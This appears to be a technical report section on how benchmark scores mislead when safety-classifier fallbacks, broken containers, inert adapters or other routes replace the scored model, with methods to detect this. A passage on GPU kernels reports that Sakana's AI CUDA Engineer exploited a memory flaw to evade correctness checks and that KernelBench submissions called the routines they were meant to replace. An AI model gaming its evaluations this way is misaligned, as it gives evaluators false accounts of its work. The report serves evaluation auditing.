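1. The difference between the scores, 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points, comes entirely from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly. At least 37.62% of the questions therefore went to Opus 4.8.
2. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.56% of all the questions itself, so it answered at least that many. At most 44.44% went to Opus 4.8.
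3. If f was 37.62%, Fable 5's accuracy on the remaining questions was 55.56 ÷ 62.38, or about 89%. A larger f would make that accuracy higher, up to 100%.
4. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.8 got between about 85% and 100% of the diverted questions right.

The 93.18% score is probably an average of two or more runs, because no whole number of correct answers out of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions gives that percentage. The limits still hold if Vals AI averaged the same runs for both scores, but not if it reran the test with the fallback switched off.

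Fable 5's accuracy on all 198 questions could have been anywhere from 55.56% to 100%, because it never answered the diverted questions and might have got all of them wrong or all of them right. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own tests. That makes the top of the range much more plausible than the bottom, but Anthropic used its own set-up, and outsiders couldn't check the score because they had no access to Mythos 5.

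A tester can narrow the range by publishing the number of diverted questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) did this for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fallback models helped on 23 of 267 tasks, and counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%. These percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes, which gives the following split:

| Route | Tasks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
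| Fable 5.1 alone | 244 | 211 | 86.5% |
| With a fallback model | 23 | 16 | 69.6% |
| Total | 267 | 227 | 85.0% |

Fable 5.1's pass rate on all 267 tasks would have been between 79.0% and 87.6%, a range of less than nine points, compared with 44 points for GPQA. The lower pass rate in the second row doesn't prove that the fallback models were worse at the tasks. The classifiers may have flagged harder tasks, or the change of model may have disrupted the work.

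Anthropic's results for the same benchmark suggest something similar. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5, which handed over to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials, scored 84.3%. If those trials had been typical and the handover had not affected performance, Fable 5 should have scored about 86.9%. The shortfall of 2.6 points suggests that the flagged tasks were harder than average for Opus 4.8 or that switching partway through lowered the score. Chance could also explain part of it, since a score from 445 trials has a standard error of nearly two points.

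Fable 5 is easier to compare with Opus 4.8 than with other models. On Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8 on its own. Opus 4.8 answered the diverted 9% of questions for both scores, so with the same settings those questions should contribute about the same to each. Fable 5's whole lead must then come from the 91% of questions it answered itself, where the lead would be nearly eight points, larger than the blended score shows.

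At the other extreme, f can reach 100%. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled file. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block this kind of work, so Anthropic published no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* claims that a ranking still put Fable 5 first, in which case the score came entirely from the second model.

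### Reading the API response

A tester can only count the diverted questions if the responses identify them. By November 2026, Anthropic's API returned three signals when a developer had set up a fallback on its servers, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*:

- The model field names the model that produced the returned message.
- A fallback block in the content marks the point where one model took over from another, and names both.
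- A usage list has one entry for each attempt, with its model and token counts, and gives the fallback's attempt a different type from the others.

Suppose a tester asks Fable 5 a question about a virus, and a classifier blocks the question before Fable 5 writes anything. In the response, the model field contains "claude-opus-4-8", the content begins with a fallback block, and the usage list has an entry for Fable 5 with zero output tokens followed by one for Opus 4.8. These three signals agree in this case, but they may not in longer conversations or streamed replies.

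| Case | Model field | Fallback block | Usage list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked before any output | Opus 4.8 | Present | Both attempts |
| Later turn sent straight to the fallback | Opus 4.8 | Absent | Fallback attempt only |
| Stream switches partway through | Fable 5 in the opening event | Present at the switch | Both attempts, in the final data |

The second row results from what Anthropic calls sticky routing. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends later turns directly to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns never reach Fable 5, so there is no handover for a fallback block to mark. A tester who counts only fallback blocks would credit Fable 5 with every later answer in the conversation. The routing is "best-effort", so the API may try Fable 5 again at any point, and two runs of the same conversation can follow different routes.

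The third row arises because a stream sends text as the model writes it, so the opening event has to name a model before anyone knows whether a classifier will intervene. If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continues from the existing text. A harness that saves the model name from the opening event would attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and Opus 4.8 starts from the beginning, so whether the harness uses streaming can change the answer.

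On launch day, Anthropic staff recommended the usage list as the most reliable check. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, also reported that the API sent no fallback event if a classifier blocked a streamed request before any output. This gap no longer appears in the later documentation. Software that looked only for fallback events would have missed these cases, so a tester reading logs from June needs to know which format the API used then.

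A fallback entry in the usage list doesn't mean the fallback model answered the question, because the entry appears even if that model also refuses. Anthropic's sample code therefore counts a reply as served by the fallback only if the stop reason is not a refusal.

Fallback limits can also change the score, even when the logging is correct. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original refusal, so a tester who sends too many questions at once may get fewer Opus 4.8 answers and a lower blended score. Anthropic's batch service doesn't support server-side fallback, and it labels a refused request "succeeded" because the request went through. An ordinary server error on Fable 5 never triggers Anthropic's fallback, though it would trigger OpenRouter's by default.

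All these signals come from Anthropic and depend on its own labels. They are good evidence about ordinary fallbacks because Anthropic also uses the attempts for billing, so mislabelled attempts would produce wrong bills. But the invisible safeguards of 9 June would not have changed any of these signals.

### How Inspect logs a handover

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program, records these signals in its own log fields. A tester names one or more fallback models when starting a run. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that the log then stores the model that produced each output, the model the tester requested, the number of requests the fallback served and the API's list of attempts. Inspect also records turns that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback, which are the main omission from the fallback blocks, and gives them an empty list of handovers.

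Beside each test question, Inspect shows the total number of fallbacks across all model calls made for that question, including calls by helper agents and by a model acting as grader. A count of one might mean that Opus 4.8 answered the question, or that it graded an answer Fable 5 had written. The tester has to open the entry to find out which.

Without a fallback, a refusal can easily be scored as a wrong answer. The API reports a successful request with a refusal as its stop reason, and the content is empty if the classifier acted before any output. Inspect treats this as ordinary model output and normally passes it to the scorer, which finds no correct answer and gives zero. The average therefore doesn't distinguish a question about viruses that the classifier blocked from one that the model couldn't answer.

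Inspect supports the fallback option only on Anthropic's own API. It ignores the option, with a warning, on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services and in batch mode, so a tester who asks for a fallback may not get one. Two testers could run the same command through different companies and get results like Vals AI's 93.18% and 55.56%.

Inspect has a setting, off by default, that turns a refusal into an error. On its own, it stops the entire run at the first refusal, so most testers would combine it with another setting that lets the run continue. The refused questions then appear as errors instead of wrong answers. Testers still need an aggregation rule for how to count them, as they do for crashes.

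### Scoring the model or the service

People who want to know what a set of weights can do have good reason to object to a blended score. If Opus 4.8 answers a chemistry question, that doesn't show what Fable 5 knows about chemistry. The weights are what matter for some purposes, such as judging how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. Anthropic itself used Mythos 5 for many of its published capability tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

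The case for scoring the service is that only a small group could use those weights without the classifiers. A company choosing a model for chemistry work would learn little from a score it could never obtain. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* takes this side and argues that testers should report both a model's best performance and what developers can count on.

An app user got an Opus 4.8 answer to a flagged question, but an API customer who hadn't set up a fallback got no answer. Vals AI's two GPQA scores roughly correspond to what these two customers received. Both scores are correct, but it would be a mistake to call the lower one "the model's accuracy", because most of the gap between them comes from questions that Fable 5 never answered.

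A score for the service can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* reports that a 6 August update to Fable 5's biology classifier substantially reduced false alarms. A GPQA run from June could therefore send different questions to the fallback than a run from September. The score should be listed with the date of the run, or with the version of the classifiers if Anthropic publishes it.

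The article's conclusion that the safeguards also made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly is too strong for tests that rarely triggered them. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Anthropic measured 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5, so the safeguards made almost no difference to the total. The argument over what to score matters most for tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

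Agent tasks complicate both positions, because a single task can contain work by two models. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that on most of its tests, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. If a fallback model then finishes the task, crediting either model alone would be misleading. Counting such tasks separately, as Vals AI and Agents' Last Exam did, avoids dividing the credit.

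### Labels on later models

Fallbacks now affect Anthropic models outside the Fable line. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 4.8 answers some cybersecurity requests sent to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, and Opus 5 answers some biology and language-model development requests sent to Opus 5.5. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning fail without a fallback. A benchmark run on Opus 5.5 could therefore include answers from three models and a few refusals.

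Developers can name the fallback models themselves or choose "default", which lets Anthropic pick one according to the kind of request. Anthropic doesn't publish these choices for each model and may change them. Writing "default fallback" in a report therefore identifies the policy but not the models that answered, which the tester has to get from the individual responses.

Artificial Analysis uses the label "Default Fallback" on its leaderboard. Its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* lists Fable 5.1 at 53 with the label and Opus 5 at 51 without it. Opus 5 also has classifiers that can decline requests, so without a count of refusals, a reader can't tell whether it answered every question or lost marks to refusals.

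Anthropic's labels have become more specific. The results table on *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a newer model, has a note that the Claude scores include the safeguards unless marked otherwise. For cybersecurity tests, the table gives scores for Mythos 5.2 and marks those for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". Eligible customers can also use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day prompt storage, which could remove ARC Prize's objection.

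For one science benchmark, the table gives scores for both versions, 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. It doesn't give the share of tasks that went to another model, and readers can't work it out from the 0.7-point gap. The same gap could arise if the safeguards diverted 2% of tasks and the fallback did far worse on them than Mythos 5.2, or if they diverted 20% and the fallback did nearly as well.

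## Incidents in which the trained component never ran

Fable 5's testers could count the diverted questions because Anthropic's API identified the model behind each reply. The results in the incidents below came without such a label, so someone had to work out afterwards that something other than the trained component had produced them.

Incident reports show that these faults happen, but not how often. Unnoticed faults go unreported, and many teams probably fix the ones they notice without publishing anything.

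### Fifty patients, one report

*Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* describes one team's entry in a 2026 challenge to write dental reports from 3D X-ray scans of the jaws. Each team submitted a container, a package holding a program and the files it needs, and the organisers ran it on their own platform.

The team had put its model in a directory inside the container. The platform attached a storage volume at the same location, which hid the model's files. The program couldn't load the model, so it used its fallback, a 52-token paragraph written into the code. It saved this as the patient's report and finished with exit code zero, the usual signal that a program ended normally. The team's own computers didn't attach a volume there, so the team hadn't seen the problem in its tests. Because of the failure, the team ranked roughly fourteen places lower.

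The team worked out the cause by scoring the fixed paragraph against the clinicians' reports in its training data and comparing the results with the failed entry's scores. BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words a report shares with a clinician's report, and METEOR mainly rewards covering the clinician's words. The last row shows the entry the team submitted after the repair.

| Reports scored | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
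|---|---:|---:|
| Failed entry, 50 test cases | 0.0161 ± 0.0129 | 0.1088 ± 0.0284 |
| Fixed paragraph, training cases | 0.0111 ± 0.0139 | 0.0984 ± 0.0350 |
| Repaired entry, 50 test cases | 0.0943 ± 0.0354 | 0.3542 ± 0.0599 |

The first two rows have similar averages and similar spreads, and the team concluded that all 50 patients had received the paragraph.

The match is less exact than it looks. The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but suppose they are standard deviations across cases. The standard error of an average over 50 cases is the standard deviation divided by √50, or 0.0018 for BLEU-4 and 0.0040 for METEOR. The averages differ by 0.0050 and 0.0104, which is 2.7 and 2.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 comparisons.

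If the ± figures were standard errors, both gaps could easily be due to chance. That reading is less likely, because standard errors shrink as the number of cases grows, and the ± figures for the training cases are no smaller than those for the 50 test cases. The ± figure for BLEU-4 is puzzling on either reading, because the team calculated BLEU-4 once over the whole set instead of averaging it over cases.

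However, the two rows also use different reference reports. The 50 test cases came from a dental centre that supplied no training data, and each centre phrases reports in its own way. The repaired entry's BLEU-4 on these cases was about a third lower than the team had estimated by holding out each training centre in turn. A new centre could therefore easily shift the fixed paragraph's scores too.

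The spread of the scores is better evidence than their average that all 50 patients got the paragraph. Three working reports from the hidden model would account for the higher average if they averaged about 0.27 on METEOR, as one of the team's image models did on the public cases. But three scores so far above the rest would have produced a standard deviation of at least 0.040, and the actual figure was 0.028.

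The scores and the hidden directory, which explains how it could have happened, are together strong circumstantial evidence. A log of the route behind each report would have settled the question without any arithmetic. A hash of each saved report would also have settled it, because 50 copies of one paragraph have the same hash.

### The repair, and the next failure

The team moved the report's sentences and the rules for choosing them into the program's own code, so they remain available when a volume is mounted over the model directory. The new program reads only the scan's header, which contains measurements such as the image's dimensions, so it still runs if the image is damaged or the GPU is missing.

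The program also has four layers, each able to write a valid report by itself. The top layer chooses sentences to suit the scan. If it fails, the program falls back to a constant report, then to a shorter built-in text, and finally to whatever a bare file write can produce. The team now tests the container with an empty directory in place of the model's and requires exactly the same report as before.

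More fallbacks make a missing report less likely, but they also make a bypass easier to miss. Suppose there are four layers, and each fails on 10% of cases, independently of the others. Out of 10,000 patients, the top layer fails for 1,000, but only one of them gets no report. A team that watches only for missing reports would miss the other 999 failures.

Better fallbacks also make a bypass harder to detect from the scores. The first failure was exposed because the old fallback paragraph scored so badly that the team looked for a fault. On the 622 public cases, the new constant fallback report scored 0.3524 on METEOR and the top layer scored 0.3431, so the METEOR score might rise if the top layer stopped working for every patient. BLEU-4 would fall only slightly, from 0.1268 to 0.1157. To make a bypass visible, the program would need to log which layer wrote each report.

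Even when every layer works, a reader could easily credit the wrong component for a score. The team had trained a 29-million-parameter model on the images, but it did no better than chance at predicting which statements belonged in a report. The repaired entry doesn't use that model. It writes the same eight sentences for every patient and uses five small statistical models to determine from the header whether to include five more. None of these sentences depends on what the scan shows inside the jaw, yet the entry came first on METEOR and third overall in the automatic ranking.

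### Adapters that load and change nothing

Suppose the tester of Alder-8B adds an adapter trained on school mathematics, and the score stays at 70%. The adapter may not have helped, or the model may have run without it.

Most adapters use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each chosen weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B. The adapted model then computes with

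W + s × B × A

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If B × A is almost zero, or if the software never attaches it, the model computes with W alone. Any score then belongs to the base model.

*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports a public adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that has almost no effect on the model. Its publisher describes it as a programming specialist. The adapter loads normally, and its 160 MB file is larger than those of the four adapters that passed the team's checks. But the total size of its changes to the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is only 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the other four. On ten short prompts, the model's most likely next token was the same with and without the adapter, and every benchmark score changed by less than half a point.

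A hash of the adapter's file would have been correct throughout, because the file was the published adapter. But it would have been more useful to record the size of the weight change, which a tester can calculate before asking the model any questions.

The team also found an adapter with the opposite problem. Its page on the sharing site listed it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named the older Llama 3 as its base. The researchers were studying the effects of merging several adapters into one model. Adding this adapter to a merge of four sound ones lowered the GSM8K score from 61.5% to 38.1%.

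However, this adapter looked normal on the ten short prompts. With it loaded, the model's most likely next token matched the base model's 80% of the time, the same rate as for a programming adapter that had passed the checks. A quick comparison with the base model can therefore catch an adapter that does nothing, but it may miss one that doesn't fit the base model. In this case, the base model's name in the configuration file revealed the mismatch.

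### How a working adapter gets lost

A working adapter can also fail to reach the model. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the guide to a popular adapter library, warns of a common error: loading a trained adapter with the function meant for creating a new one. A new LoRA adapter normally starts with the matrix B set to all zeros, so B × A is zero and the model gives the base model's answers.

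Layers can also be skipped during training without an error. The user gives the library a list of layer names to adapt, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the library raises an error only if it finds none of them. If it finds one name out of six, training goes ahead on that type of layer alone. One of the team's models stores three attention matrices as a single block, so a list that names them separately would miss all three unless someone splits the block first.

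The team's harness now stops at any unmatched name and logs the layers the adapter attached to. The researchers added such checks after finding defects and near misses in their own trial runs, which had finished normally and produced plausible numbers.

Other teams have reported faults that leave an adapter partly working:

- *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of adapters trained on documents, averaged several adapters at once. With N adapters, the code should have scaled each one's change by 1/N. It scaled both A and B by 1/N before multiplying them, which scaled the change by 1/N². With ten adapters, each would have had 1% of its trained strength instead of 10%. The researchers had been ready to report the results.
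- *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) examined another team's code. Training had changed the base model's own weights as well as the adapter, but the save command kept only the adapter. Anyone who later put that adapter on the original base would be testing a combination that never existed during training.
- *RLearner-LLM* (2026) used two rounds of fine-tuning. The second adapter works properly only on a model that already includes the first. On the original base, it gives a model that drifts back towards the base model's behaviour.

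In all of these cases, the log needs to describe the model after loading. It should list the adapters in the order the software applied them, with the layers each one reached and the size of the change it made.

Sometimes a software update exposes the fault. In a bug record for Enterprise Linux AI, Red Hat engineers describe adapters that had been faulty in the company's pipelines for some time. Older versions of vLLM, a common runtime, had accepted them without an error, but a newer version raised one. The fault had also affected the adapters' accuracy at classification. If the runtime version were logged with each score, engineers could tell which scores to recheck.

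Aharon and colleagues also took a random sample of 80 public adapters from search results for two base models. Of the 62 that loaded, 11 failed the check on the size of the weight change, which is the closest figure here to a failure rate. But the check rejects any adapter below 1.0, and an adapter that passed with 1.07 changed the most likely next token on three of the ten prompts, so some of the 11 may have real effects. The sample also does not measure how many published scores rely on such adapters.

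### Fast code that skips the calculation

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. Developers now ask language models to write faster kernels. A benchmark for this task runs each new kernel alongside a trusted version and compares their outputs and running times.

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer and claimed that its kernels commonly ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside programmers reran some of the kernels and didn't get those speeds. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

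A test program can run the trusted version first and then free the memory that holds its answer. The new kernel gets the same memory for its output, does almost nothing and finishes at once. The checker then reads the trusted version's answer from that memory, accepts it as the new kernel's output and records an enormous speedup.

Audits of KernelBench, a public benchmark for generated kernels, have described another shortcut, in which the submitted code calls the library routine it was supposed to replace, sometimes only as a fallback when the new kernel fails. The answer is correct and the timing is genuine, but both come from the library routine.

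In these cases the language model ran and wrote the code, but the new kernel got credit for a calculation it hadn't performed. A list of the routines that the GPU executed during each test would expose the library calls. Filling the output memory with meaningless values before each run would expose a kernel that writes nothing. Saving the kernel's source code also helps, but a reader could still miss a shortcut that depends on a flaw in the test program.

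### A shopping app and its contractors

Nate, a company founded in 2018, claimed that its app used AI to complete purchases at any online shop. The US Department of Justice later indicted its founder, who had raised more than $40 million, on charges of defrauding investors. According to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud*, prosecutors allege that contractors in the Philippines and Romania, or bots, completed the transactions instead.

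Journalists had raised the issue in 2022, before the charges. Unnamed sources told them that people had handled between 60% and 100% of transactions during 2021, so the exact share is uncertain.

Customers had little chance of noticing, because a person and a program can place the same order at the same shop. Using people as a fallback is normal, provided the company discloses it. Supporting the claim about AI required a record of whether a person or a program had completed each purchase.

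The record would have to name the program that handled each purchase and note any human help. A yes-or-no field for automation wouldn't be enough, because the alleged bots were automated too. A company that wanted to mislead investors could falsify this record, but its payments to contractors would be harder to explain away.

### What to check before blaming the model

Verma recommends an order of checks for a run that fails, stalls or gives an implausible result. The order comes from faults in Verma's own work, and Verma doesn't claim to have measured how many faults the checks catch.

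1. Confirm that the results file exists and contains the expected metrics. In one case, a wrong path in a command led to exit code zero and no metrics.
2. Require a real generated answer. One server could list its models but failed when asked to generate text.
3. Check that the run had the intended GPU and released its memory afterwards. A leftover process can keep running after the program that started it has ended.
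4. Check from inside every container that the storage and the checkpoint are visible. In one set-up, the path to shared storage actually led to the container's own temporary disk.
5. Compare the versions of the runtime, tokenizer, chat template and other software with the run record.
6. Read the raw outputs and check that the scorer treats them sensibly.

Only after these checks would Verma treat the result as evidence about the model or the system.

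The failed dental entry would have passed the first two checks, because every patient had a report containing real text. The fourth check would have found the hidden directory, but only if someone had run it on the organisers' platform. Reading two or three of the reports for the sixth check would also have revealed the failure.

The programming adapter that did nothing could pass all six checks because its file was in place, its name and version were right, and Llama 3.1 writes sensible answers without an adapter. A tester who uses adapters should therefore also check the size of the weight change and which layers it reached.

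Verma's procedure starts when a result looks wrong, but a bypass often produces a result that looks fine. Alder-8B's 72% is plausible enough that nobody would investigate it, even though a larger model had answered ten of the questions. The checks on storage, versions and raw outputs are therefore also worth doing on runs that look successful.

When a run fails, Verma advises keeping the launch settings, the container's exact identity, the checkpoint's identity, the exit code, and the state of the GPU and storage. The incident record should also include the cause, the fix, the repeat run, and whether any claim about the model still stands.

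## Experiments that disable or replace the component

A tester who suspects that Alder-8B didn't produce all the answers attributed to it can disable the model and run the benchmark again. Unlike a log, this experiment doesn't depend on the routes being labelled correctly. But it requires control of the machine that runs the model, so customers of a remote service usually have to compare the service's replies statistically with those of a trusted copy instead.

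### Six tests and their expected results

The tester should use the same machine and software as the scored run, because some faults, like the one in the dental-scan entry, appear only on one platform.

| Test | If Alder-8B does the work | If something else answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the weights and restart | The run stops with an error | Answers keep arriving |
| Load random weights | Replies turn into nonsense | Some replies still make sense |
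| Run the fallback alone | It scores far below the full system | It scores about the same |
| Change a detail that only the model could notice | The answer changes to match | The answer stays the same |
| Count the replies that the model completes | At least one per question | Fewer than the number of questions |
| Repeat a question, then change its numbers | The repeat takes about as long, and the new numbers get a new answer | The repeat comes back at once, or the old answer returns |

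A result from the right-hand column shows that another route can supply answers. Showing that it did so in the scored run takes more work.

### Removing the weights, or loading the wrong ones

With the weights removed, the run should stop with an error message and a non-zero exit code, and report no score. With the wrapper around Alder-8B, the local runtime would instead fail on all 100 questions, the wrapper would forward each one to Cedar-L, and the score would rise from 72% to perhaps 90%. This would expose the fallback, but not how often the wrapper had used it in the original run. To find that out, the tester has to restore the weights, switch off the fallback and repeat that run, and the ten memory errors then appear.

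After the tester deletes a checkpoint, a server that was already running may still hold the weights in memory, and some software automatically downloads the missing checkpoint again. To make sure the model is unavailable, the tester should restart the server and block its internet access.

A tester can also replace the model's weights with random ones. These load normally, so they don't trigger a fallback that runs only after a crash, and the model outputs nonsense. If the same ten questions ran out of memory as before, Cedar-L would again get nine of them right, and the score reported for Alder-8B would be 9%. A model with random weights should score close to zero on arithmetic, so the nine points must have come from elsewhere. On a test with four answer options per question, the tester should expect up to 25% from guessing.

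For a fine-tuned model, the base weights are the better replacement. If the fine-tuned model and its base give the same replies to every prompt, the runtime probably never loaded the fine-tuning or the fine-tuning changed almost nothing, as with the public programming adapter. Comparing replies is more sensitive than comparing scores, because two models can each get 70 questions right and still answer many of them differently.

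### Running the fallback alone

The fallback's score when it runs alone limits how much it can have added to a blended score. Suppose the fallback handled a share t of the items in the blended run, and gets a share a of the whole test right when it runs alone. If it answers each item the same way in both runs, it contributed at most the smaller of t and a. For Cedar-L, t is 10% and a is about 90%, so the limit is ten points, and the fallback actually contributed nine.

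*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of accounting for a system that builds AI agents. Each answer from a language model has to pass a formal check. The model gets up to five attempts, and after each failure the system feeds back the conditions the attempt broke. If all five fail, a fallback supplies an answer that the system has already proved will pass. An answer that passes is permissible but may still be wrong.

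The team tested the system on five benchmarks. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent adds annotations to a program so a verifier can prove it correct. The retail and airline tests are customer-service conversations, and GSM-Symbolic requires mathematical expressions. The gains are in percentage points over the best competing method.

| Benchmark | Gain | Fallback alone | Fallback gave the final output | Gain without fallback items |
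|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEvalDafny | 10.1 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.1 |
| DafnyBench | 7.5 | 29.3% | 7.9% | 5.9 |
| Retail | 11.4 | 5.2% | 15.6% | 10.6 |
| Airline | 13.2 | 5.4% | 21.6% | 9.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 21.3 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 21.3 |

On four of the benchmarks, the fallback alone scores at most 5.4%, so it can't explain gains of ten points or more. On DafnyBench, however, the fallback returns the program unchanged, and 29.3% of programs already pass the verifier. It handled 7.9% of the items, so by the rule above it could have supplied the entire gain of 7.5 points. Only the last column, which requires a record of the route each item took, shows that most of the gain remains without the fallback.

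The HumanEvalDafny figures suggest how the team calculated that column. The percentages fit a test set of 99 programs, of which the full system proved 96 and the best competing method proved 86. The fallback gave the final output for five programs, and since only three programs failed, at least two of those five must have passed. If we count exactly two fallback successes as failures, the lead falls from ten programs to eight, or 8.1 points, which matches the table. This rule is strict, because the competing method's successes on the same programs still count. It doesn't reproduce the airline figure, though. The airline percentages fit 38 conversations, each worth about 2.6 points, and the gain fell by 3.5 points, which isn't a whole number of conversations.

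Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the formal checks, which they say push the search towards better agents by ruling out shortcuts. Another of their experiments supports this: the same system proved 84.8% of the HumanEvalDafny programs without otherwise altering them when the checks were removed, compared with 97.0% when they were in place. Excluding the fallback items doesn't by itself prove the explanation.

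### A simple substitute and an unchanged repeat

Sometimes the trained component does run, but a much simpler one would work as well. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controlled by a large model with fixed weights. When the robot seemed to stall, a small trained network took over for 40 steps and then returned control to the large model. This raised the success rate on a hammer task by 13.5 percentage points.

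The team then replaced the trained network with a script that moved the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier. The script raised the success rate by 14.9 points with the same trigger and by 15.3 points with a plain timer. The team detected no difference between the script and the trained network, although the results did not consistently meet its standard for calling them equivalent. Pausing the arm changed the success rate by less than two points, so interruption alone was not enough to produce the gains.

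These experiments also included a control that any replacement test needs. Of the attempts that had failed without the network, 63.5% succeeded when it intervened, but 43.2% succeeded when the team reran the robot from the same starting point without it. A tester who replaces Alder-8B's weights and sees 15 answers change should also check how many change when they rerun the test with the original weights.

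### Changing what the system can and cannot see

If the baker fills 7 boxes instead of 6, the right answer changes from 81 to 95. A fixed text would stay the same. But Cedar-L would also output 95, so this change can't distinguish one capable model from another. To do that, the tester needs an input that produces different outputs from the two models, such as a question about an invented fact that appeared only in Alder-8B's fine-tuning data.

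The opposite experiment changes something the system should have no access to, and the expected result is no change. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it to audit cascades, which send each question to a small, cheap model first and then use a router to decide whether to call a larger one. A faulty router might use the reference answer to call the larger model only when the small one is wrong, which would make its decisions appear excellent.

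The first layer of checks examines the log. For example, every answer the router used must match a call it paid for, and the remaining budget must equal the starting budget minus the recorded costs. If the router reads the reference answer without logging the read, these checks cannot detect it. The final answers, number of calls and total cost can also match those of a run that never read the reference answer, so checking them alone cannot distinguish the two runs.

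The second layer is an intervention. For the baker problem, it could work like this:

1. The small model answers 81 with low confidence. The router stops there, and the log looks normal.
2. The auditor changes the stored reference answer from 81 to 90. The question, the small model's reply, the remaining budget and the random seed stay the same.
3. The auditor runs the router again. An honest router stops as before, because nothing it is allowed to see has changed.
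4. If the router now pays for the larger model, it must have used the reference answer.

The auditor can do the same with an answer from the larger model that the router hasn't yet requested. The earliest decision that changes also shows where in the run the hidden information first had an effect.

Hu and colleagues inserted faults into cascade runs to test the two layers together. The audit detected 99.83% of the faults that left traces in the log and 99.82% of the unlogged reads, with no false alarms on clean runs. Correcting the faulty runs changed the conclusion about quality and cost in 34.03% of the comparisons.

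The researchers chose the faults themselves, so these rates may not carry over to accidental faults. A clean result also covers only the hidden fields, decision points and random seeds the auditor tried. For example, a router that reads the question's position in the file would pass an audit that changes only the reference answers.

### Counting replies and repeating questions

A counter inside the runtime has to count completed replies. After Alder-8B's 100 questions, it would have read 90, whereas a counter of attempts in the wrapper would have read 100, including the ten that crashed.

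*Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (Mohr, Dujany and Freitas, 2026) defines a similar measure for a system that turns questions into database queries. An optional rule-based solver tries each question before the language model does. The solver's "fire rate" is the share of questions whose form it supports and for which it finds an acceptable solution. The solver builds the queries for those questions, so the language model should get no credit for them.

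To look for a cache, the tester can send the baker problem twice and time the replies. Timing is more useful than checking for identical wording, since many models give the same reply each time at a temperature of zero. Many runtimes legitimately save their calculations for a prompt they have already read, which shortens the wait for the first token, but the model still has to write the rest of the reply. If a 500-token reply arrives all at once, it probably came from storage. As a second check, the tester can change 6 boxes to 7. A cache that looks up answers by question number will still return 81.

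### MLPerf's compliance tests

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark suite run by the industry body MLCommons, routinely requires such tests. It measures how fast computer systems run trained models. A company runs the suite on its own hardware, once for accuracy and once for speed, so it could in principle use the full model for the accuracy run and something faster for the speed run.

| Test | What the submitter does | What it can expose |
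|---|---|---|
| TEST01 | Saves a sample of answers during a speed run and compares them with the accuracy run | A quicker, less accurate route during the speed run |
| TEST04 | Sends the same item repeatedly and compares the speed with an ordinary run | Stored answers |
| TEST06 | Checks the tokens of a language model's replies against the reported counts, along with their first token and end marker | Padded or miscounted output |
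| TEST07 | Measures accuracy on GPQA questions in speed mode | A loss of accuracy in speed mode |
| TEST09 | Compares the average reply length with the reference version | Shortened replies that save time |

The tests MLPerf requires depend on the model. A list that predates TEST07 and TEST09 includes TEST01 and TEST04 for the image classifier ResNet-50, TEST06 for Llama 2 70B and two other language models, and no tests for the older GPT-J.

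MLCommons (2026) introduced TEST07 and TEST09 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in version 6.0 of the suite. The gpt-oss benchmark uses different questions for accuracy and speed, so good answers in the accuracy run don't show that the answers in the speed run were good. TEST07 uses only one of the three accuracy datasets because running all three would have taken too much compute.

TEST09 requires the average reply length in the speed run to be within 10% of the reference average. A bypass that gave a one-line reply to 8% of the questions would lower the average by about 8%, so it could still pass. The test is better suited to catching a system that shortens every reply.

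To run a compliance test, the submitter places a file named audit.config in the folder where the benchmark starts. LoadGen, the program that sends the test items, finds the file and changes its settings. The submitter then runs the benchmark as usual, runs a checking script and uploads the logs with the results. The submitter has to do this for every submitted run.

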